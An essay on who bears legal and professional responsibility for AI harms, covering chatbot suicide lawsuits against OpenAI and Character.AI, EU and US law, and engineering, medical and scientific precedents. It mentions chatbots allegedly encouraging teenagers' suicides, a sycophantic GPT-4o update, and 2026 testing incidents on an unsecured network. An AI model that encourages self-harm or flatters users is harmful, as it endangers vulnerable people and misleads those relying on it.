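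In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). It also argued that his own "misuse", including "unforeseeable use", had caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). OpenAI's terms prohibit using the service for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

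Defendants usually list every available defence at this stage, so the filing shows what OpenAI may argue at trial rather than what it can prove. The words "in part" also matter, because if a jury found that a user's conduct caused 20% of the harm, his family would usually receive 20% less. In American product cases, misuse generally defeats a claim completely only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it.

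The weak point in OpenAI's defense is its claim that the use was unforeseeable. Vulnerable teenagers were bound to be among hundreds of millions of users, and a company can't easily call a use unforeseeable if its own software was detecting it. The 100 referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI, because they bear on whether its precautions were reasonable, but they don't excuse what the chatbot said the rest of the time.

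No court has yet had to choose between these accounts. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that, as of 1 December, the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies: suing a company that did not run the product

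Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become intensely attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, as well as the company's two founders and Google.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. According to the complaint, they asked to release it in 2021 and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and hired both founders back.

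Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the technology, people and computers, and knew the technology was dangerous.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed nearly all of Garcia's claims to proceed (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). She ruled at the earliest stage of the case, when a judge has to assume that everything in the complaint is true, so she decided only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved her allegations.

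Garcia argued that Google had manufactured a component of the app. Conway answered that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. She cited an earlier case in which a generic drug company copied the label of a brand-name medicine, and the court did not treat the brand-name company as the label's supplier. On this reasoning, researchers who publish a method do not become manufacturers when someone else turns it into a product.

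But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model had been invented and first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Conway thought this could amount to substantial participation in building Google's models into the app. She contrasted it with a case about car seats, where working with the carmaker on the design had not been enough.

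The rule for component parts fits the allegation about the model's origin better than the allegation about computing, because a cloud company that rents out processors is closer to an electricity supplier than to the maker of a defective part. Conway relied on Garcia's claim that Google had tailored its services to this customer, a claim Google could have disputed with evidence later.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which required her to show that Google gave substantial help and actually knew about the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Conway accepted that Google's internal reports and its employees' research on the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew. The complaint quoted a 2021 paper, which Timnit Gebru had co-written while at Google, warning that people attribute too much meaning to a language model's text.

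A safety researcher's warning can therefore become evidence against the company that employed them. This gives companies a reason to discourage such research, or at least to keep it out of writing. But a company that responds to a warning will also have a record of its response. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway could not yet consider any corrections that Google or Character Technologies had made after 2021. Such evidence might have changed the result later, at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence before trial.

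Three other parts of the order affected all the defendants:

- **Product.** Conway treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Claims about the ideas that the characters expressed did not qualify.
- **Duty.** She held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. This is convincing for Character Technologies but much less so for Google, which had not released the app.
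- **Free speech.** She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on this and let the founders raise the objection again afterwards. This is perhaps the most worrying part of the case for individual researchers, though Garcia accused the founders of setting up a company to get around Google's safety rules, which is very different from writing a paper.

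The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle the case before trial, on terms they did not disclose. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the settlement covered Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other families' cases. Garcia's lawyer had called the order "historic", and it gives later claimants an argument to use. But it is one trial judge's ruling on untested allegations, and nobody has established that Google was liable.

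Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debts, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. The costs were probably the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't explain what will happen to the lawsuits against the company.

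A family with an unresolved claim would now have good reason to pursue Google, but might recover only part of its loss. Suppose a Florida jury put 70% of the fault on Character Technologies and 30% on Google. Under the state's rule for most negligence cases, Google would owe only 30% of the damages, however little the bankrupt Character Technologies could pay.

Another lawsuit may test what happens when the deployer is a public body. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's claim that Google carelessly made a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot available on school-issued laptops. Google developed the chatbot, but a school gave the laptop to their 13-year-old daughter. This case is also at an early stage.

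### The EU's AI Act and its exemptions

The AI Act imposes duties on organisations and lets regulators fine them, but it doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data, have a copyright policy, and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to firms that build on it. In the pharmacy case, that explanation could have given the software firm some warning about the developer's test results. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

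Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, will have to manage risks, check their training data and design the system so that people can supervise it. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to supervise it. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

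The AI Act's exemption for scientific research lets a university build and study a model freely, but a company that later puts the same model on the market has the duties of a provider. This is a reasonable answer to Baio's complaint about data laundering, at least under the Act.

Under the open-source exemption, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the explanation for downstream firms. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data, and the exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risks. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that restrict people to research or non-commercial use, so the original LLaMA licence would not have qualified.

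The Act's rule about suppliers comes closest to covering dataset builders. Anyone who supplies tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help the provider will get. People who publish components other than general-purpose models under a free and open licence are exempt, though the Act's preamble encourages them to document their work. The forum-data group would therefore probably have no legal duty to write its datasheet.

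### The new Product Liability Directive

Compensation depends mainly on national law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and does not require proof of carelessness. An injured person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of private property or data. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so Mobley and Moffatt would have had to rely on other laws.

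If the pharmacy launches its chatbot in January 2027, the customer could claim against the software firm as the chatbot's manufacturer and against the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. She might also be able to claim against the pharmacy chain, because a company that puts its own name on a product can count as its manufacturer. If several of them are liable, they are jointly and severally liable. A defendant can't reduce what it owes her because another company contributed to the harm, though her own fault may reduce it. Contract terms can't exclude the liability.

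She would also get help proving her claim. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, she may only have to show that a defect was likely. In the pharmacy case, disclosure could reveal the 3 errors in 100.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers or academics who wrote it. Whether the directive covers datasets is less clear, because it does not treat information as a product but defines components broadly enough to include intangible items. Researchers who publish data without charge still seem unlikely to face claims.

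This is a better division than one based on whether the work was originally academic, because the company that sells the product chose to use the material, could have checked it, and earns money from it. But a victim gets nothing under the directive if a faulty open-source program reaches her without any company in between.

### California and federal law

California's AB 316 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy. The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach may be among the law's first important tests.

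AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't determine which party should pay. Defendants can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was more at fault. OpenAI could therefore raise its misuse defence, since it would be blaming a user rather than the software. Developers and deployers can still blame each other.

A separate California law, SB 243, applies to any company that makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, whether or not it trained the model. Since January 2026, these deployers have had to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue.

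Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from liability for information that someone else provides. Schneier contrasts ordinary search results with AI summaries, which rewrite other people's words. On that view, a company whose AI generates a false accusation has provided the information itself and should get no protection. American courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text.

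Newer federal proposals differ on whether to limit or expand developers' liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers for defective AI under federal law, and would make deployers liable if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. Both are still bills, as are the more recent proposals that followed the testing incidents.

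In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself can't repeal those laws, and the White House's March 2026 proposal to protect developers from state penalties would need an act of Congress. Negligence and product liability claims like Garcia's don't depend on any AI statute, so striking down California's new laws would not end them.

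### The case for placing liability upstream

A developer can correct a fault once for every product that uses its model. If a pharmacy loses a lawsuit over the model's bad advice, it may add a warning to its own website, but the same model will go on giving bad advice elsewhere. The developer is also often richer than its customers, which is a reason to have it insure against losses but does not make it more blameworthy.

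Holding only deployers liable would also encourage developers to sell risky models and pass the cost on by contract. A claim against the party closest to the victim may also be worthless, as the example of the insolvent software firm shows.

One obstacle for claimants is proof, because nobody can easily identify the part of a model that went wrong. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting claimants in negligence cases use something like the malfunction doctrine from product liability, under which a court can infer a defect from the way a product failed. For example, if a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, the owner doesn't need to identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan also proposes extending developers' duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, where a model's behavior closely resembles seriously wrongful human conduct.

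This works best for behavior that no acceptable model should show, such as encouraging a child's suicide. It is harder to apply to an occasional wrong answer about ibuprofen, which even a carefully made model may give.

Ramakrishnan does not think lawsuits are enough and calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects. Society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and liability may discourage them from looking. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation under which government bodies or neutral experts investigate risks in advance.

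Other scholars object mainly to strict liability. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that it could discourage companies from offering systems that do more good than harm (quoted in JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld warns that strict liability for businesses could raise insurance costs so much that it hurts the people it was supposed to protect. These are serious objections to making developers pay for every harm, but they don't justify excusing a developer that ignored its own test results.

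The law also has to limit how far up the supply chain liability extends. Hong Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (2026) would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, though it accepts that open-sourcing may increase misuse. Judge Conway's distinction between public technology and a supplied component has a similar result. Both approaches would protect most academic researchers but leave a company exposed to liability if it supplied a model to a particular customer and helped build the product.

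### The case for placing liability on deployers

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI systems as agents of whoever deploys them. An airline that hired a person to answer questions would be liable for that person's false promises. If it could escape liability by using a chatbot, it would have a reason to replace careful employees with unreliable software.

The deployer also chooses the use, profits from it, and is usually the only company the victim can name. Liability gives it a reason to choose a better model, limit the topics the model discusses, or keep a pharmacist available. The rule would spare researchers and small open-source developers from lawsuits about products they had never heard of.

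Holding the deployer liable is clearly right for statements a company makes in its own name. Moffatt should not have had to find out whether the airline or its supplier caused the mistake. Deployer liability is less satisfactory when the fault is hidden inside the model, because the deployer may have done everything a careful customer could, and it cannot retrain the model even after losing a lawsuit.

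Supporters of deployer liability can reply that a deployer should pay the victim and then recover the money from the developer. In theory, deployers would refuse to buy models from developers that didn't agree to this. Large deployers might negotiate such an agreement, but small software firms generally have to accept the developer's standard terms. Deployer liability therefore puts pressure on developers only if deployers have enough bargaining power, or if the law gives them a right to reimbursement that a contract cannot remove.

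## Lessons from engineering, medicine and the sciences

A right to reimbursement determines who bears a loss after somebody gets hurt. Engineers, doctors and some scientists also work under older rules about who must check what beforehand, and some of them can lose the right to practise if they skip those checks. Most of these rules followed a disaster, but biologists wrote some of theirs before anything had gone wrong.

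### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The engineers had designed the walkways to hang, one above the other, from the same long steel rods. Havens Steel, which made the parts, had trouble fabricating this design and proposed two sets of rods, one to hold up the fourth-floor walkway and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, because they now had to support both walkways.

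Daniel Duncan was the project engineer at G.C.E. International, the firm responsible for the structural engineering. When a technician asked him about the change, he said it was "basically the same". He also assured an architect that it was safe, without having done the necessary calculations. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had put his professional seal on the structural drawings without reviewing the crucial one or making sure somebody else had.

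Duncan said he had expected Havens to design the connections, but Havens thought the drawings showed that the engineers had already done so. The change was one fault, and another was that the connections in the original drawings did not meet the city's building code. Federal investigators concluded that the collapse most probably happened because the connections were too weak (summarised in NIST, 2011). The connections failed under about half the load that the code required them to bear.

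The engineers had also missed a second chance. Part of the lobby roof fell during construction, and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). State law already made an engineer who sealed a plan responsible for the whole project, unless he disclaimed parts of it in writing. The judges held that Gillum could not pass this responsibility to Duncan, and that the custom of leaving connections to the fabricator did not excuse the engineers.

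The judges also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because the breach was complete once the unchecked design became part of the building. This makes discipline much simpler than a lawsuit. Nobody had to work out what share of the 114 deaths came from a missing calculation. The judges looked at the engineers' conduct as a whole, and accepted that any one of the omissions might have been harmless alone.

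The technician who had asked the right question was not penalized. Under Missouri's rule, the people with the power to stop the mistake were held responsible for it, including the one who had not looked.

### The Challenger launch

In the Challenger case, engineers examined the risk, but managers overruled them. Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

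George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch Challenger, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting to the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

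Boisjoly's evidence had gaps, since he could not quantify the danger and gas had leaked past an O-ring even on a flight at 75°F. His position was a little like that of the testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off", though far more was at stake. In such cases, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that they would fail, and could not.

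Requiring managers to sign off on the launch did not prevent the Challenger disaster. Joseph Kilminster, another Thiokol vice-president, had signed a certificate of flight readiness on 9 January that did not mention the O-rings, and he later signed the company's reversed recommendation, which supported launching. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had waived a formal launch restriction for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know the restriction existed.

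President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which questioned the managers at length. When one of its members asked Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, whether he was the one who decided not to take the matter higher, he answered, "That is correct, sir." The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Thompson could not find an answer like Reinartz's in the September 11 report.

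The commission could name people but not punish them. Thiokol later gave up $10 million of its fee without admitting liability. It also demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had argued for delaying the launch and had told the commission about the objections. The company reinstated him after members of Congress protested.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator, and NASA created one. But in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing seven more people. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, cites both accidents as cases where dissenting views did not reach the right decision-makers. In Columbia's case, managers had declined to get pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which might have shown the damage to its wing.

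*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA changed its engineering and safety oversight after the Columbia accident. The accident's investigators wanted an independent engineering authority that would control safety requirements and every waiver of them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA moved away from its first plan for this authority and settled on engineering and safety staff whose funding and reporting lines are separate from those of the projects they check. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent and appeal as far as the Administrator, and the rules forbid retribution.

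OpenAI's leaders appoint its safety advisers, who have much less independence. But NASA expects a dissenter to bring data and a well-supported argument, according to Hyde and colleagues. Boisjoly had told the meeting that he had no more data, so he might have lost under this process too. A dissent process helps most if the people who want to launch also have to prove their case.

A manager remains responsible even when there is an independent check. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, the programme manager is still responsible for running the programme safely, although someone else has to approve waivers.

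### Who answers for a prescription drug

Nobody signs for a whole medicine as Gillum signed for a hotel's structure. The duties are spread over several parties, each of whom can lose something:

| Party | Main duty | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers running a trial | Protect the participants and record the results honestly | The right to test unapproved drugs |
| Manufacturer | Test the drug, write the warnings and report side effects after sale | Approval of the drug, and damages in court |
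| Regulator | Judge whether the benefits justify the risks | Public trust; it rarely has to pay |
| Prescribing doctor | Decide whether the drug suits this patient, and explain the risks | A medical licence, and damages in court |

In the United States, the doctor leading a trial of an unapproved drug normally signs a form promising to conduct or supervise it personally. Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, was sentenced to 57 months in prison after fabricating data in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek. The manufacturer, Sanofi-Aventis, had relied on her results, and the FDA also held it responsible, in a 2007 warning letter, for failing to monitor the trial properly.

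Responsibility can pass from one party to the next, but only if the relevant information passes with it. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), the California Supreme Court explains the "learned intermediary" rule, under which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. Once the maker has adequately warned the doctor, the doctor must tell the patient what she needs to know. The rule exists because doctors are better placed than patients to understand a treatment's benefits and risks.

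In this case, a woman blamed her memory loss on a device used for electroconvulsive therapy. The manufacturer argued that, even if its warning had been inadequate, she had to prove that a stronger one would have stopped her doctor from prescribing the treatment. Cooley (2024), a law firm, reports that the judges unanimously rejected this argument. A patient can also win by showing that her doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a sensible person in her position would then have refused the treatment.

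An AI developer might want the same protection when it sells a model to another company. The developer in the pharmacy case could not reasonably claim it, because it never told the software firm about the 3 errors in 100. Even with a full warning, the comparison would be weak, because a doctor has years of training, knows the patient and can lose a licence. The software firm lacks that training and never meets the customer. When someone asks ChatGPT directly about ibuprofen, there is no intermediary.

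The developer could still adopt half of the rule. It could give its business customers the equivalent of a drug label, listing measured error and the uses it has not tested, and accept that its own duty continues until it does so. Under current contracts, developers pass the duty to check outputs on to customers without giving them such a label.

### The L'Aquila scientists

Researchers often fear that courts will punish them for honest mistakes, and many thought this had happened in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Small earthquakes had shaken the area since October 2008, and an amateur seismologist was alarming people by predicting a large one. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent leading experts to meet there on 31 March 2009. In a phone call the day before, he described the meeting as a media move to reassure people and "shut up any imbecile".

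In an hour-long meeting, the scientists agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One of them, Franco Barberi, added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings. But the media broadcast an interview that Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had given before the meeting. He said there was no danger, claimed that the tremors were usefully releasing energy, and suggested a glass of local wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people.

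In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charges covered 29 of the deaths, according to Eos. An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later; *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from the national geophysics institute (INGV), records the ruling on the scientists.

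The first judge thought the scientists shared the department's duty to protect and inform the public, and should have corrected misleading statements. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) explains that the higher courts separated these duties. The scientists had to give the best available scientific advice, while the department had to decide on precautions and answer for what it told the public. According to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*, the appeal judges found that De Bernardinis was the only expert whose words were proven to be linked to what some victims did.

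This seems the right result for criminal liability, but it does not clear the scientists of all blame. Imperiale and Vanclay think some of them were complicit in a political stunt, or naive about it. Two of the scientists phoned Bertolaso that evening to say the meeting had gone "as instructed". US Geological Survey scientist Lucy Jones agreed with the acquittals but told Physics World, in *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, that scientists need to take responsibility for how their information reaches the public.

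Lab safety teams are in a similar position when their company announces that a model is safe. A tester who reports the errors accurately should not be liable for somebody else's misleading press release. But if she sees the release and knows it is false, she has a duty to object and to keep a record of her objection. The only record of the one-hour L'Aquila meeting was brief minutes, and the courts spent years working out who had said what.

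The higher courts also relied on the fact that no regulation specified what a proper risk assessment had to include, so they would not convict the scientists for leaving out the weakness of the city's buildings. In Kansas City, by contrast, a building code set out the load that the walkway connections had to bear. When a profession has no such standard, its members are harder to punish, whether or not they are at fault.

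### Asilomar and the rules for dangerous biology

Biologists accepted duties before their work had led to a product or harmed anyone. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that new bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

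The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Safer experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants thought nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. Their motives were not purely altruistic, since lawyers at the meeting had warned them about legal liability.

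The agreement lasted because research funding depended on it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned it into guidelines. The lead researcher has to follow them, a committee at the university has to review the work, and NIH can withdraw funding if either fails to do so. Today at least two of the committee's members must come from outside the institution. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval. He lost NIH grants and resigned as head of his department.

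The meeting also had faults. Its organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, and most of the people judging the danger wanted to do the experiments themselves. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH later relaxed many of the rules. As with GPT-2, nobody can tell whether the caution prevented harm or was unnecessary.

Funding rules also don't bind anyone who doesn't need the funder's money. The United States therefore regulates work on the most dangerous germs and toxins through a law that covers companies as well as universities. A laboratory has to register and name a "responsible official", and the government can stop its work. In 2007 officials suspended this research at Texas A&M University after it failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, and the university later paid $1 million.

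The rules for experiments that could make a germ more dangerous have been less stable. A 2024 federal policy made researchers responsible for identifying such work, their institutions for reviewing it and the funding agency for approving the riskiest projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy and suspend funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. Under his order, violators can be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

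AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. Its 23 principles include one making the designers and builders of advanced AI partly responsible for the moral consequences of its use, but there is no penalty for violating it. Conference ethics reviews come a little closer to enforcement, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model. A funder like NIH would have little power over the largest AI developers, which pay for their own research. The law on dangerous germs is a better precedent for regulating these companies, because it depends on what a laboratory has rather than on who funds it.

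### Which of these safeguards AI has in 2026

These cases have four useful safeguards between them, though no single case had them all. AI has partial versions of three.

| Safeguard | An older example | The closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who signs | Gillum's seal on the drawings | OpenAI's rules give launch decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, but outsiders rarely learn who approved a particular launch |
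| Power to refuse | The FDA can reject a drug | A committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release; general-purpose models need no such approval from a US regulator |
| A licence that can be lost | Missouri revoked the engineers' licences | People who train or release models in the United States need no professional licence |
| Independent investigation | A presidential commission questioned NASA's managers | METR is investigating the 2026 testing incidents with Anthropic's cooperation, and state attorneys general can issue subpoenas |

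A signature offers little assurance if the signer cannot refuse or has no reason to. Kilminster signed for Thiokol while a major customer was pressing for a launch. Gillum's seal offered more assurance because he could lose his career for misusing it, but he still did not read the drawing. The threat of punishment probably works better when people know that somebody will check their work.

Independent investigation, which the Therac-25 accidents never had, seems the easiest practice to copy. METR's work depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and another company could refuse. The US National Transportation Safety Board has the legal power to investigate every civil aircraft accident. It doesn't decide who is liable, and the law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar body for AI would ease the worry that companies will stop looking for harm if their findings end up in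 court.

These cases don't prove that the safeguards prevent accidents, because nobody knows how many more bridges would have collapsed or drugs caused harm without them, and NASA lost a second shuttle even after its first reform. But the safeguards did make it possible to find out who had decided what, which the public can't do for most AI launches.

### The ACM code and its penalties

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, revised its Code of Ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm, evaluate systems thoroughly and report signs of danger, by whistleblowing if necessary. They should take "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing those risks while the system is in use, or not deploy it.

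Read strictly, that rule would have been a good one for the GPT-4o update. It applies to both researchers and company engineers, so a member cannot avoid it by saying the product belongs to someone else.

The ACM can do little to enforce its principles. It can investigate a complaint and, in a serious case, expel a member, but membership is voluntary and an expelled engineer can still train models. The penalties matter more to academics, who are furthest from the product, because the ACM runs many conferences and journals and can exclude people from them.

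The code may not change many decisions either. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and found no significant difference between their answers and the others'. The experiment used a brief reading and invented dilemmas, so it is weak evidence of how the code affects someone who has to defend a real decision to a manager. An employee may find it easier to refuse if she can point to a rule her whole profession accepts. The rule would help her more if the profession also supported her when the company fired her.

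### Should AI practitioners need a licence?

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would develop technical standards together and discipline those who broke them. Sharma's main reason is that a profession gives its members a duty to the public that can override an employer's orders. Boisjoly had no such protection, and Lund might have held to his engineering judgment if approving the launch had put a licence at risk.

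Others have proposed licensing companies instead. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the development of models above a certain level of capability. A company licence lets a regulator stop a launch, but it doesn't identify the person inside the company who ignored a warning. Voluntary certificates, such as those for specialists in AI governance, are weaker still. They can show that someone passed an exam, but people can do the same work without a certificate.

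Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed licensing the following year, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A national licensing exam started in 2013, and its organisers dropped it after 2019 because only 81 people had taken it. Employers did not ask for the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one.

The ACM's objection about standards is still serious for AI. An examiner could have checked Duncan's work with a formula and a building code, but there is no accepted calculation for how much a chatbot may flatter people. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rising risk. A licence based on today's methods might certify people in techniques that are out of date in two years, or give the public false confidence.

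The field can agree on minimum standards without agreeing on everything. Several failures in this history came from skipping checks that nobody disputes. Irregular's customers could have tested whether the network was closed, and LAION could have compared its images with known abuse material. A professional board could punish omissions like these without settling how to align a superhuman model.

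Licensing could also protect the companies and people already in the business. Large developers can afford lawyers, exams and paperwork that a student with an open-weight model cannot. Critics suspected Altman of wanting this advantage. A 2015 White House report on licensing across the American economy found that licensing often raised prices and limited who could work, with little evidence of better quality. If established AI engineers wrote the exam, they might exclude outsiders like Baio, Thiel or the Twitter users who found the bias in PULSE. These outsiders would not need a licence if the rule covered only the release of powerful commercial models.

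Another danger is that junior people will be punished, because the easiest person to discipline is often the one who did the hands-on work, such as the undergraduates who built PULSE or the xAI employee who changed Grok's instructions. Missouri's law avoided this by attaching responsibility to the seal, which a technician did not have. An AI version of the law would have to do the same and also stop companies from appointing a junior employee to sign.

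Engineering is also a less straightforward precedent than supporters of licensing sometimes suggest, because a language model that millions of people use is more like a car than a single hotel. Missouri exempted engineers employed by manufacturers, including the steel fabricator's staff, and many other states have similar exemptions, so most of the people who design American cars and electronics have no licence. Governments regulate the product and sue the company instead.

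British banking offers a compromise that would not require anyone to pass an exam in AI. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 in 2023 because he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready for the move without making sure that the bank had properly checked the supplier's readiness.

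Anthropic's tests at Irregular failed in much the same way. Under a rule like this, one named executive would have had to make sure somebody checked the network, and could not have called the failure a misunderstanding between two companies. The rule would not affect researchers who only publish their work, and it would not require anyone to define an AI engineer. It would do little about a small developer with no senior managers, or one that publishes its weights from a country with no such law.
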